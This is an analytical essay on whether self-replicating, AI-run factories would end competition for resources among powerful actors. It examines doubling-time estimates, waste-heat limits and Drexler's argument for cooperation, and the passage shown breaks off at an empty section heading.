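# Would self-replicating factories end competition for resources among powerful actors?

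## The claim and the argument behind it

A self-replicating factory is a set of automated mines, plants and robots that can together build a copy of the whole set without human labour. A drilling rig need not make drilling rigs, as long as something else in the set does. Nobody has built such a factory, but several leaders of the technology industry expect to, and they expect it to make goods in enormous quantities. This expectation leads easily to the political prediction that states and the owners of large technology firms will stop competing over resources, because any of them could have more by letting its factories multiply. Other people think they would still compete for land and ore, which no factory can make, or for rank, or because they fear what a rival's factories might produce.

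### Machines that copy themselves

The mathematician John von Neumann took up the idea in the 1940s as a problem in logic. Sceptics held that a machine can only make something simpler than itself, and that to copy itself it would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among spare parts that follows instructions on a tape for which part to pick up and where to attach it. Once it has built a second machine, it copies the tape onto a blank one inside the new machine and switches the new machine on. Because the machine copies the tape directly, the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself. Von Neumann later gave a formal proof for a more abstract version, a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states.

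His floating machine was given its parts. In 1980 a NASA summer study asked where they would come from, and *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents its design for a factory on the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" would land, take a year to unpack itself, and then produce its own mass in new equipment every working year. Robots would strip-mine the soil, a chemical plant would separate it into metals and minerals, other machines would cast and assemble the parts, and a canopy of solar cells would supply the power. The engineers judged such a system by its closure, meaning how far it could provide all the materials, energy and control it needs. They did not count on full closure. Earlier work on space factories that did not copy themselves had put attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent. The rest, which engineers nicknamed "vitamin parts", included microelectronics,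 ball bearings and precision instruments. That remainder matters for the politics as well as the engineering, because a factory that can make 95 per cent of itself can still grow only as fast as somebody is willing to sell it the remaining 5 per cent.

The scheme was attractive because of its short doubling time, the time an automated economy takes to double its physical output or its stock of machines. The team calculated that if all the finished machines help to build each new one, output passes a million tons a year after ten working years. After eighteen, it approaches four billion tons, roughly humanity's yearly industrial output at the time. These projections are less solid than they look, because the same table gives only 51,200 tons and 13 million tons under plain doubling, and each working year takes two calendar years. The team also thought that Earth might achieve self-replication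 without a lunar pod, because a national industry that runs itself is already "for all practical purposes" a self-replicating system. Today's forecasters mostly mean this version, an ordinary economy that no longer needs workers.

### Who promises abundance, and who doubts it

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, has been making the promise for years. In a September 2026 interview, he predicted "universal high income" and added that "it's not clear to me that money will even matter in the future" (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*). He said robots will provide a castle for anyone who wants one. A few days later, he sat beside President Trump at the White House and spoke of an "age of abundance" (Hilotin, 2026, *Elon Musk*). He ties the promise directly to self-copying machines. In a February 2026 post, he called Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus "the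 first Von Neumann machine", able to build a civilisation unaided on any suitable planet (reproduced in Finviz, 2026). The guiding principles in Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) begin with "Growth is infinite" and continue that growth in one area "does not require decline in another". This comes close to predicting an end to competition for resources, because there is little to compete for if one actor's gain is not another's loss.

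In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes the mechanism more fully. He supposes that people make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". The robots then run the whole supply chain, from digging ore to driving trucks to working the factories, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described to Fortune (2026) a future of "radical abundance", with a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years. But according to a summary of another interview, *Google DeepMind’s CEO Thinks AI Will Make Humans Less Selfish*, he thinks abundance requires people to turn away from zero-sum games, in which one side wins only what the other loses. On this view, rivalry has to ease before abundance can come, which reverses the claim that abundance would end rivalry.

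Many of the doubts concern the robots. *Elon Musk predicts 'agonizingly slow' Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Musk himself forecast an "agonizingly slow" start for Optimus, and Fore notes that he keeps moving the date of abundance back. Axios' *Musk* (2025) described Tesla's goal as "gauzy". In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate about self-sufficient AI, one speaker doubted that the humanoids now on sale come anywhere near people in handling objects, and the discussion assumed production of about 10,000 a year. A columnist, in *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?*, likened such writing to a teenager's first science-fiction novel. The idea already had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters" by the late 1970s, according to a remark quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). Mockery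 doesn't settle the question, and the doubt about dexterity, though valid, bears more on when such factories could exist than on whether they could.

Other writers accept that machines could create abundance but worry that the people who own them might still compete. The legal scholar Kop (2022), in *Abundance and Equality*, expects technology to end scarcity in more and more areas, "but not everywhere or for everybody", and thinks that people go on wanting more after their needs are met. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, holds that advanced AI could give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy, but its list of dangers includes races to grab resources beyond Earth and a takeover by whoever controls the most capable AI.

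### What the words cover

Abundance here means enough output to give everyone a rich material life. Goods can still be scarce under abundance, because economists call anything with a price scarce, however low the price. In the example of Musk's castle, the walls and furniture are reproducible goods, which factories can make more of. The hill under the castle is a fixed resource, like ore, sunlight or room in orbit, which factories can use but cannot make more of. If the owner wants the castle because it is grander than the neighbours' houses, it is also a positional good. The value of a positional good to its owner depends on having more or better than others have, so the castle would no longer be special to that owner if robots built one for everybody.

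The powerful actors in the prediction are states, blocs of states, and the firms or individuals who own large parts of the automated economy. The public promises, however, mostly describe what ordinary households would receive, and households lack things that factories could supply. Musk, by contrast, could have afforded a castle long ago, and by Fore's account his fortune grew by some $300 billion in 2026. If such actors compete today, an unmet need for goods is unlikely to be the whole reason.

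Competition means any costly effort to get a larger share than a rival, and conflict is the part of it that uses or threatens force. The phrase "competition for resources" also runs together three activities that could end at different times:

- Market rivalry: buyers bid for the same copper or the same chips, and the loser pays more or goes without.
- An arms race or growth race: each side builds faster because the other does, even if the two never bid for the same thing and both already have more than they can use.
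- Seizure by force: one side takes a mine, a strait or a factory from whoever holds it.

The version of the claim worth testing is that powerful actors would stop racing each other and stop using force. Abundance might make seizing resources pointless and still speed up a race, because a factory that can double every year can make missiles as easily as houses. Market competition would continue wherever anything still had a price, but few people would count that as a failure of the prediction.

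### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Factories can copy themselves, so output grows far beyond present needs.
2. The more an actor has, the less it values a larger share.
3. Nothing the actor still wants is both scarce and worth fighting for.
4. The actor has no other reason, such as security, to seek more than its rivals have.

Therefore competition among powerful actors ends.

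The best-known version of the argument comes from the engineer Drexler (2018), who argued in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that with a thousand times the resources, cooperation becomes the safer way to be better off. A critic could reject any of the premises, and rejecting each one implies a different future.

A critic of premise 1 can say that closure will stay incomplete, or that copying will be too slow to matter for decades. Even if the premise is true, it covers only total output, which can grow a thousandfold while most of the growth belongs to one owner.

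Premise 2 depends on what actors want. Satiable goals, such as being well fed and safely housed, can be nearly fulfilled with a finite amount of resources. Unbounded goals, such as having as many minds or monuments as possible, are always better served by more. Altman himself expects people to find "new things to want" as they grow richer. An actor can also lose interest in each extra ton of steel without losing interest in a larger share of the world's output. Suppose, as economists often do, that each doubling of its holdings is worth the same to an actor. An extra ton then matters less as the actor grows richer, but moving from a tenth of the world's output to a fifth is worth just as much when output is vast as when it is small.

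Fixed resources and positional goods are the obvious problem for premise 3, and the truth of premise 1 makes it worse, because multiplying factories use up ground, ore and sunlight. The NASA team estimated that about three billion of its seeds would cover the Moon's entire surface, which would take about 45 calendar years from a single landing if the team's faster schedule continued. The team also foresaw that other nations might see the project as an American grab at common property. Still, premise 3 has two conditions, and a thing can be scarce without being worth a fight. Two owners who want the same hill may be better off dividing it, or one may buy the other out.

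Premise 4 fails if actors fear one another. A government that has every good it could want may still worry that a neighbour has ten times as many factories, because they could give the neighbour a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others if it chooses. A treaty would help only if the stronger side kept it, and the two may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a bargain but one cannot be trusted to keep it once it has grown stronger. A milder form of this worry appears in Freitas and Gilbreath, where the team expects nations without the technology to fear a widening gulf between haves and have-nots. Of the four denials, this one damages the argument most, because actors with satiable goals and no shortages can still fear one another.

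### Before the plenty arrives

Even if all four premises eventually come true, there would still be a build-out phase, the first years of automation, when the machines that will make goods plentiful are themselves scarce. Altman's first million robots belong to this phase. During it, a robot or a chip plant is worth far more than the goods it makes because it can also help make its successors, and an actor that expects plenty later has even more reason to want those machines now.

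Small leads matter a great deal under such growth. If two rivals both double their factories every year and one starts three years earlier, it will have eight times as many as the other for as long as both grow at the same pace. If it uses that lead to claim the best land, the richest ore or the useful orbits, the rivals might later stop competing because the contest has already settled who owns what and left little to win.

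The value of a lead depends partly on whether rivals can get the technology. The NASA team doubted that any government or company could contain it for long. An owner might sell only sterile factories, which make goods but lack a vital part of the self-copying process. The team expected a black market in kits that would restore the missing ability. If the team was right, latecomers would soon have self-replicating factories, though they would still be behind by the number of doublings they had missed.

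## How much such factories could produce, and how soon

The value of a lead of a few doublings depends on how long each doubling takes. World energy use, a fair proxy for physical output, has grown roughly tenfold in a century (Murphy, *Limits to economic growth*, 2022), which means it has doubled about every thirty years. Two recent estimates put the doubling time of an economy that no longer needs workers at about one year.

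### Where the one-year figure comes from

The earlier estimate appears in a rough research note, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), in which Davidson and Hadshar expect automation to go through three stages. In the first, AI directs human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, software advises them as they work, and AI planners reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would double the average worker's output, that better management would triple the average firm's output, and that people who lose office jobs to AI would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise output roughly tenfold. This rise could happen only once, and it would need far more power and raw material than today's grids and mines supply.

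In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots, so the more robots there are, the faster new ones can be made. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines on the scale of atoms assemble larger things. Small organisms copy themselves faster than large ones: fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore take days or weeks as the fastest that an advanced physical economy could double. This estimate is less firm than the numbers for the second stage, because it relies on an analogy between animals and machines that nobody yet knows how to make.

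Davidson and Hadshar reach those numbers in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers had about $2.10 of physical capital for every dollar of value they produced. If all that value took the form of new buildings and machines, their capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI managers could get two to four times as much out of the same equipment, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

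The other route starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, at the pace of the best workers, would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year, and would earn back its price in five months. But that price covers only rented space in an existing factory. If robots are to double every few months, their owners must build new factories just as fast, when a factory now takes a year or two to build, and they cannot spread the cost over a decade. These corrections raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. Free AI engineering might halve the estimate. Davidson and Hadshar trust this route less than the other, and elsewhere in the note they widen their estimate to "a few years".

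Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, made a more careful estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The estimate assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, but no other new technology. Binder argues that an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot.

The method rests on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. A toy economy shows how such a table yields a growth rate. Suppose there is only one good, which serves as material, fuel and machine. To produce one unit a year, the economy uses up *a* units as materials and *d* units to replace worn-out machines,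 and it needs *k* units of machines in place. If nobody consumes anything, the remaining 1 − *a* − *d* becomes new machines, and output grows each year at the rate

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *k*

With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, *g* is 0.67 and output doubles in about a year. Binder does the same calculation with the American tables for 2017, the latest detailed set, which cover 402 industries. Each of the three letters becomes a grid of numbers. One of those numbers, for example, is how much machinery a steel mill must have for each dollar of steel. Von Neumann worked out how to find the one mix of industries that can all expand at the same pace with nothing left over. That pace is the fastest the economy can sustain.

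To supply the labor, Binder adds robots and computers to the inputs each industry needs. *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, the first of the technical papers behind the essay, assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces about four workers because it runs almost continuously. The computing needed to match a human brain is much less certain, with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. After allowances for poorer ores and construction delays, output doubles in about 14 months if factories run as they would in a national emergency, and in nine months if every plant runs 168 hours a week.

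This result depends less on cheap robots than one might expect. The main limit on the pace is how much steel, machinery and building work it takes to make more steel mills and machine shops. In part 1, making both robots and chips ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years at today's factory hours. That is still far less than thirty years, but Binder's essay goes slightly too far in saying that the higher costs would make no significant difference.

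People would also want to consume some of the output. Binder calculates that if they consumed half of it, the economy and the flow of goods to households would both double every 20 months. A standard economic model of saving gives a doubling time of 14 to 26 months in part 1, so 20 months is a reasonable middle figure.

Production methods would also change, because today's are designed to save labour, which would be almost free. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* estimates the effect of removing offices and driver's cabs, replacing long-lasting machines with cheap short-lived ones, and bringing back some old techniques. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers used less machinery per ton than a 2017 mill with five, which makes it the better design when robots are cheap. With these changes, Binder's central range falls to four to eight months, though this depends on extrapolating from evidence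 about small changes in wages to an enormous one.

The two estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder, among others, with suggesting their first approach, and both calculations divide the present cost of capital by its present output. The estimates do show that nothing in ordinary manufacturing would make a doubling take decades once workers are no longer scarce.

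### The squeeze before the plenty

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already consists mostly of mines, power plants and machine shops. Today's economy mostly serves consumers, and *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* models how long the changeover would take. Machinery and metals, which start small, double within months. Energy grows the slowest of the essential industries because it is already large and power stations need so much capital. If factory hours and household consumption stay at today's levels, energy output takes a little over four years to double and about two more to double again. By then the economy is growing at close to its fastest pace.

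Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise in those first years before they fall, because investors would outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction crews. Factory employment might also rise while the boom lasted. Even afterwards, abundance would take time to arrive. Bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. And since people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, an economy that put half its output into new machines would have to grow about sixteenfold before households received ten times what they get today.

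The market for memory chips is a small, current example of such a squeeze. DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and AI servers, has run short because companies are building AI data centres faster than chipmakers can supply them. Worldwide DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369 per cent from a year earlier, while shipments rose by only about 4 per cent, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. On average, buyers paid about four and a half times as much for the same quantity.

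DRAM prices rose more slowly in the autumn, but supply did not recover. Industry sources quoted by Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, expect shipments from the leading makers to fall by 30 to 50 per cent for another two to three quarters. The head of the Taiwanese memory firm Team Group told Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, that the worst of the shortage would last through mid-2027 and that supply was unlikely to match demand before late 2028.

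More money bought hardly any more chips within the year. That gives some support to an objection from readers of part 1, that chipmaking is too complex and slow to expand every year however much investors spend. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital a self-copying economy needs, and that starting more plants can offset a longer wait for each one. The shortage does not refute Binder's reply, because memory makers still depend on human builders and engineers and have reason to expand cautiously. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) warns of possible overcapacity later. But the shortage does show what the early years could be like for anyone who needs the same parts as the richest buyers.

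Robots themselves are at a much earlier stage. Davidson and Hadshar put the number of humanoids produced worldwide by May 2025 at fewer than 100,000. In Part 2's projection, the robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year after full automation, which would take more than seven doublings from that level. Binder reported in August 2026 that robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes after training on recordings of people operating them by remote control. The Chinese firm Unitree sold a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Despite their low prices, these robots may still be poor substitutes for factory workers, and Musk's own forecast of a slow start for Tesla's Optimus suggests that they are.

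Software has advanced faster. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and AI has begun to solve long-open mathematical problems. Yet Binder judged that AI systems were not close to general human ability, and he had tried and failed to automate his own job. If he is right that the main obstacle to useful robots has been control rather than motors or metal, progress in software could quickly make factory robots more capable. So far, software progress has led to capable demonstrations but not to an industry that runs itself.

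### Counting the doublings

The table shows how long it takes to reach each size once fast growth is under way. To make the arithmetic concrete, the calendar dates assume a start at the beginning of 2030, the earlier of two dates Binder mentions for the arrival of human-level AI (the other is 2050). A later start would delay every date by the same amount.

| Growth in output | Doublings | If output doubles every year | If output doubles every 20 months |
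|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 1 year (start of 2031) | 1.7 years (2031) |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 3.3 years (2033) | 5.5 years (2035) |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 6.6 years (2036) | 11.1 years (2041) |
| 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 10 years (end of 2039) | 16.6 years (2046) |

These times leave out the slow start. If the first doubling takes four years and the second takes two, as in Binder's model of the changeover, the economy grows tenfold in seven or eight years. It grows a thousandfold in about 14 years if each later doubling takes one year, or in about 19 if each takes 20 months.

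### The heat limit

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. If the energy comes from fuel or nuclear reactions, that heat adds to what the Sun supplies, and cutting carbon emissions does not remove it. The effect is small at present. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the world's energy use, averaged over the Earth's surface, at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. The second figure is about 68 times the first, so about six doublings of energy use would make waste heat as strong a source of warming as those gases are today.

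A simple energy balance shows what happens after that. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface, and it must radiate away whatever it takes in. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, extra heat of *Q* watts per square metre warms a planet with an average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C) by

Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^¼ − 1]

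Six doublings of energy use would warm the Earth by a little under 1°C. Nine would warm it by about 6°C, which Balbi and Lingam, drawing on ecological models, say might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Ten doublings, which correspond to a thousandfold economy, would warm it by between 11 and 12°C. Warming of around 12°C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals to survive. The tenth doubling would therefore add about as much warming as the first nine combined, and at Binder's pace it would take a year.

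The formula is crude, but it agrees with full climate models for small amounts of waste heat. *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions* (Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner, 2019) found that today's waste heat warms the planet by 0.010 to 0.016°C and that a tenfold increase would add 0.1 to 0.2°C. Balbi and Lingam think their figures are more likely too low than too high at large scales, because they leave out further changes in the climate. The oceans also absorb heat slowly, so an economy that doubled every year could grow far past a safe level of waste heat before the full warming appeared.

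Murphy made a similar calculation for ordinary growth and found that Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He used this to show that such growth must stop. Four centuries at his rate is about 13 doublings, which self-replicating factories that double every year would complete in about 13 years.

Solar power would allow more energy use within the limit, because sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. It adds heat only where dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that this cuts the added heat to, at best, about 30 per cent of the energy used, which leaves room for fewer than two extra doublings. Steiglechner and colleagues, more optimistically, treat most renewable energy as adding little or no heat. But a thousand times today's energy use is more than a tenth of all the sunlight that reaches the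 planet, and panels turn only part of the light they catch into power.

Efficiency could help more. If every use of energy became ten times more efficient, an economy a thousand times larger would need only a hundred times as much energy, and the formula gives a bearable 1.2°C of warming, on top of any caused by greenhouse gases. Murphy expects much less than a tenfold improvement in most uses, partly because electric motors already turn 80 to 90 per cent of their energy into motion. Gains at the historical pace would also be too slow to help on this timescale. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025), a University of Chicago paper, calculates that past rates of productivity improvement could support combined economic and population growth of 1.2 per cent a year, or one doubling in 58 years.

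An economy ten or twenty times today's size would make everybody rich without producing more heat than Earth can handle. A thousandfold increase would produce too much heat unless the economy used far less energy per unit of output or did much of its work in space. This limit matters for Drexler's argument, which relies on a thousandfold increase to make cooperation the safer choice. It also means that one country's factories could produce all the heat Earth can handle, leaving no room for the production other countries were counting on.

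### The case for much slower growth

Most economists expect far slower growth. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1 per cent to American output over ten years, and objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. The objection is fair, but a better argument for slow growth allows for continued improvement in AI.

If machines do nineteen of every twenty tasks but people must still do the last one, that task can limit growth. When tasks depend on one another, as bricklaying depends on mortar, output cannot grow faster than the slowest-growing task for long. And as machine-made goods become cheap, people spend more of their income on work that still needs a human, such as childcare, so the economy's growth rate falls towards the growth rate of that work. Economists call the rising relative price of such work cost disease. In some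 of their models, growth is modest even when automation is nearly complete.

Binder accepts that cost disease is real but says it doesn't affect his estimate, which measures physical output rather than dollar value. Expensive babysitting, for example, doesn't stop anyone from building steel mills. This seems right for services that households buy, and physical output is the better measure here because it determines how many houses or missiles an actor can have. But the argument doesn't work if the supply chain itself still needs human labor. Binder replies that if only one task in twenty needed people, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. By then, he says, AI would probably have learned the task.

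The weak point is the assumption that the freed workers could do the remaining work. If that work is repairing chipmaking equipment, a million former drivers will not help much for several years. But even a twentyfold rise would exceed what Binder thinks is needed to make everyone wealthy. Such bottlenecks are more likely to prevent a thousandfold larger economy, or a one-year doubling, than to prevent abundance.

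Slow adoption is another reason for doubt, since factories took decades to reorganise around earlier technologies. Binder answers that adding an AI worker would be more like hiring a skilled person than installing a new kind of engine, and that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But chatbots spread easily because people already owned the devices needed to use them, whereas robots can't spread until there are factories to build them. Part 2 acknowledges that its model starts from a mature automated economy and so skips the early period of learning and delay. Losing a few years in that period would postpone the growth but not slow it once it began.

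Regulation could limit this growth permanently. Governments might refuse to let machines cover the countryside with mines and solar panels, and voters losing their jobs might support them. Binder expects rules to slow growth but doubts that they could stop it everywhere. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring state. If the United States gave up the robots and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. To stop growth, even an agreement between the two countries would have to restrain every other country permanently.

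None of these replies shows that the boom is likely. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's work establishes that an industrial explosion is possible but offers "very little about its likelihood". Binder comes close to agreeing in part 1, where he writes that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation will not happen, and that this forecast "may be right". The input-output tables describe only what an economy could do if machines replaced every worker. Evidence on whether machines can do so has to come from robotics.

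Growth on this scale also depends on someone wanting the output. One reader of part 1 asked who would be buying a car every other day, and another answered that arms races and projects to remake the world have no upper limit on cost. Binder also relies on competition, including in his answer to regulation. He considers it conservative to assume that owners would reinvest only half their output, because countries and companies would reinvest most of it to keep up with one another, and in an interview for Forethought's podcast he discussed why competition makes restraint unstable. Premise 1 therefore depends partly on the competition that the argument expects to disappear. If powerful actors lost interest in outgrowing each other once everyone was rich, output might level off at ten or twenty times today's and never approach a thousand times.

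## The case that plenty removes the reason to compete

The simplest reason to expect rich rivals to stop trying to outgrow one another is that people fight over what is scarce. In *Infinite Intelligence Solves Most Problems*, Pueyo traces everything people buy to land, raw materials, energy and human work. He argues that machine intelligence will make all four plentiful, even land, because engineers will learn to make other planets habitable. He thinks most wars are rooted in scarcity and would end with it. One of his readers replied that the wars in Ukraine and Syria weren't about scarcity, and that the factions in Libya, which has abundant resources, fought mainly over who would rule.

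Drexler's argument for cooperation is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on scarcity ending. He grants that resources will stay limited and that whatever one side takes, the other can't have, but he still concludes that a sensible actor would stop trying to take nearly everything.

### Drexler's argument

If two actors, A and B, each hold 0.5 of a fixed total of 1, A can reach 0.9 only by pushing B down to 0.1. Drexler measures the value of what each actor holds by its logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same. On that scale, A gains only 0.59 while B loses 1.61, but their interests are still directly opposed.

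At the 3.5 per cent a year that Drexler gives as the world's usual growth rate, the total grows by half in about twelve years. An even split would then give A and B 0.75 each, so both can gain. But if A takes 90 per cent, B ends up with 0.15, far less than it started with. B would do better keeping its original 0.5 while A took all of the growth.

With a thousandfold expansion, the order of those two outcomes reverses. If A takes all the growth, B still has only 0.5, but if A takes 90 per cent of the total, B has 100, two hundred times its original holding. An even split gives each side 500. For A, going from 0.5 to 500 adds 6.91 on the logarithmic scale, while going from 500 to 900 adds only 0.59. Trying to get that last increment could provoke a conflict that a fair-looking offer would avoid, and A might lose everything it stood to gain. In his 2018 talk, Drexler summarized this as "greed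 brings risk", and he expected disputes like the one over the South China Sea to look absurd to anyone who saw such plenty coming.

He says governments could be persuaded of this, but he doesn't forecast that they will be. In 2018 he thought officials could not seriously discuss expansion on this scale. He wanted unofficial talks between countries to produce draft agreements that governments could use when events discredited their old assumptions. He also concedes that religion, ethnicity and grievance have become causes of war in their own right, and that the effects of resource competition would persist even if the competition ended. He mostly sets security aside, claiming that defence can be made stable between unequal powers.

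### When a grab pays

Drexler doesn't say how large the risk must be to deter a grab, but a simple calculation can. Suppose A can accept half of the enlarged total or try for 90 per cent of it. If the attempt fails, A misses the whole expansion and keeps its original 0.5. Call the new total *G* and the chance of failure *q*. With logarithmic utility, the attempt is worth making if

(1 − *q*) ln(0.9*G*) + *q* ln(0.5) > ln(0.5*G*)

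which simplifies to

*q* < ln(1.8) / ln(1.8*G*)

The top of the fraction is what A gains by holding 90 per cent instead of half, and the bottom is the difference between success and failure. If the total grows by half, the highest chance of failure A should accept is 0.588 / 0.993, or 59 per cent. If it grows a thousandfold, the limit falls to 0.588 / 7.496, or about 8 per cent. A should therefore gamble only if its chance of success is above 41 per cent in the first case and 92 per cent in the second.

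An actor with linear utility values each extra unit as much as the one before. The same comparison then becomes (1 − *q*)(0.9*G*) + 0.5*q* > 0.5*G*, and the grab pays if

*q* < 0.4*G* / (0.9*G* − 0.5)

| Growth in the total | Highest chance of failure worth risking, logarithmic utility | Highest chance of failure worth risking, linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 59% | 71% |
| 10-fold | 20% | 47% |
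| 20-fold | 16% | 46% |
| 1,000-fold | 8% | 44% |

Most of the effect in the logarithmic column comes from the first tenfold expansion, which cuts the limit from 59 to 20 per cent. Waste heat might stop growth on Earth well short of a thousandfold, but this weakens Drexler's case less than his thousandfold example suggests.

The linear column is a much bigger problem for this argument. However large the total becomes, the limit never falls below 44 per cent, so an actor with linear utility would still fight for nearly everything at only slightly better than even odds. Utility can also flatten faster than the logarithm. If each doubling is worth half as much as the previous one, a thousandfold expansion lowers the limit to about one chance in 2,250, and almost no grab is worth attempting. Self-replicating factories could make an actor reckless or almost entirely peaceful, depending on its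 utility curve, which nobody has measured for states or for the owners of technology firms.

These figures also assume that a failed grab costs A all of the growth, which seems harsh for a state whose factories are copying themselves at home. If A would still hold a tenth of the new total after failing, the logarithmic limit for a thousandfold expansion rises from 8 to 27 per cent. Failure could also be worse than the example assumes. If it meant a war that destroyed nine-tenths of what A began with, the limit would be 6 per cent with thousandfold growth, but only 18 per cent even with growth of a half, because the prospect of ruin already provides most of the deterrence. Nuclear-armed rivals are in something like this position today, so plenty would add less to their caution than the first calculation implies.

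Drexler relies on the fear that a grab will meet resistance, but abundance also gives B less reason to resist. Suppose A has taken 90 per cent of the thousandfold total, leaving B with 100. If B fights, it might win back an even share of 500, or it might lose and be left with 0.5. With logarithmic utility, B should fight only if its chance of losing is below 23 per cent. If the total has grown by only half and A takes 90 per cent, B is left with 0.15 and should fight, since even defeat on the same terms would return it to 0.5. Plenty therefore makes a grab safer as well as less rewarding. If the added safety outweighs the smaller reward, the two sides might end up at peace with one of them owning 90 per cent of everything.

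Most competition also involves much smaller stakes than a bid for 90 per cent. An actor might try to increase its share of the total from 50 per cent to 55, at the risk of slipping to 45. With logarithmic utility, that is worth trying whenever the chance of failure is below about 47 per cent, whatever the size of the total, because the actor isn't risking the gains from growth. Drexler's reasoning is a good argument against seizing resources by force, but a much weaker one against an arms race or a growth race, in which each side takes many small steps and no single step is likely to start a war.

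### Half a planet

A thought experiment from online debates about wealth after advanced AI illustrates diminishing returns. Somebody who moves from a good house to a cheap flat to save money notices the difference every day. But most people struggle to think of much they could do with a whole planet and brilliant machine servants that they couldn't do with half a planet. This suggests that the benefit they get from wealth grows more slowly than logarithmically.

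One reply is that the owner could use the other half of the planet to live longer. A body needs usable energy, and so would a mind running on a computer. If each planet holds a finite supply, a whole planet would sustain its owner twice as long as half a planet. For someone who values the second billion years as highly as the first, utility is close to linear in resources, and the table's right-hand column applies. Another reply is that the owner might turn the planet into computers and attach them to their own mind, and would then certainly notice losing half of them.

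Neither reply applies to everyone, since a government could guarantee long lives regardless of wealth, and many people care far less about the distant future than about next year. But the people who want the second half-planet are the ones who would compete for it, so we can infer little about the most acquisitive owners from a typical person's contentment. The example also concerns private comfort, while states and large firms hold resources for other purposes, some of which have no natural limit.

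### One decision or ten

If an actor's utility is logarithmic in its resources, a larger share is as attractive in a rich world as in a poor one. Plenty deters an actor from seizing more only because it could lose so much future growth, so the deterrent disappears once total resources stop growing.

Drexler acknowledges this in a note, writing that his argument depends on leaders facing "what is in effect a single-step decision" about the whole expansion. With self-replicating factories, they may instead face a series of decisions. If the total doubles every year and the actors reconsider every year, the limit for each decision is ln(1.8) / ln(3.6), or 46 per cent, and it stays the same from year to year. After ten years they would be a thousand times richer, but in each of those years a grab would have been nearly as tempting as in the slow-growing world.

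In the same note, Drexler points out that someone who receives $100,000 a year would be far more excited about doubling it than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although the two gains are equal on a logarithmic scale. This may mean that people's wants flatten faster than a logarithm, in which case rivalry would fade even if the decisions came one at a time. Or people might judge sums of money relative to what they are used to, so that someone who has lived on $100 million for a few years starts to care a great deal about the second $100 million. Drexler favours the second explanation, although it is less favourable to his argument, because it implies that people would want a larger share again once the new wealth felt normal.

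Leaders would also have to expect the expansion before it happened. Suppose a leader gives thousandfold growth a one-in-ten chance and otherwise expects growth of 50 per cent. Averaging over the two possibilities, that leader should attempt a grab if the chance of failure is below 36 per cent, more than four times the limit for a leader who is sure of thousandfold growth. Most economists expect far less than thousandfold growth, so a cautious government could easily hold such a view until the factories were already multiplying. Fixing the shares in a treaty beforehand would turn the expansion into one decision, but each side would have to give up its chance of a lead while it still doubted that there would be enough for everyone.

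### Whether richer states fight less

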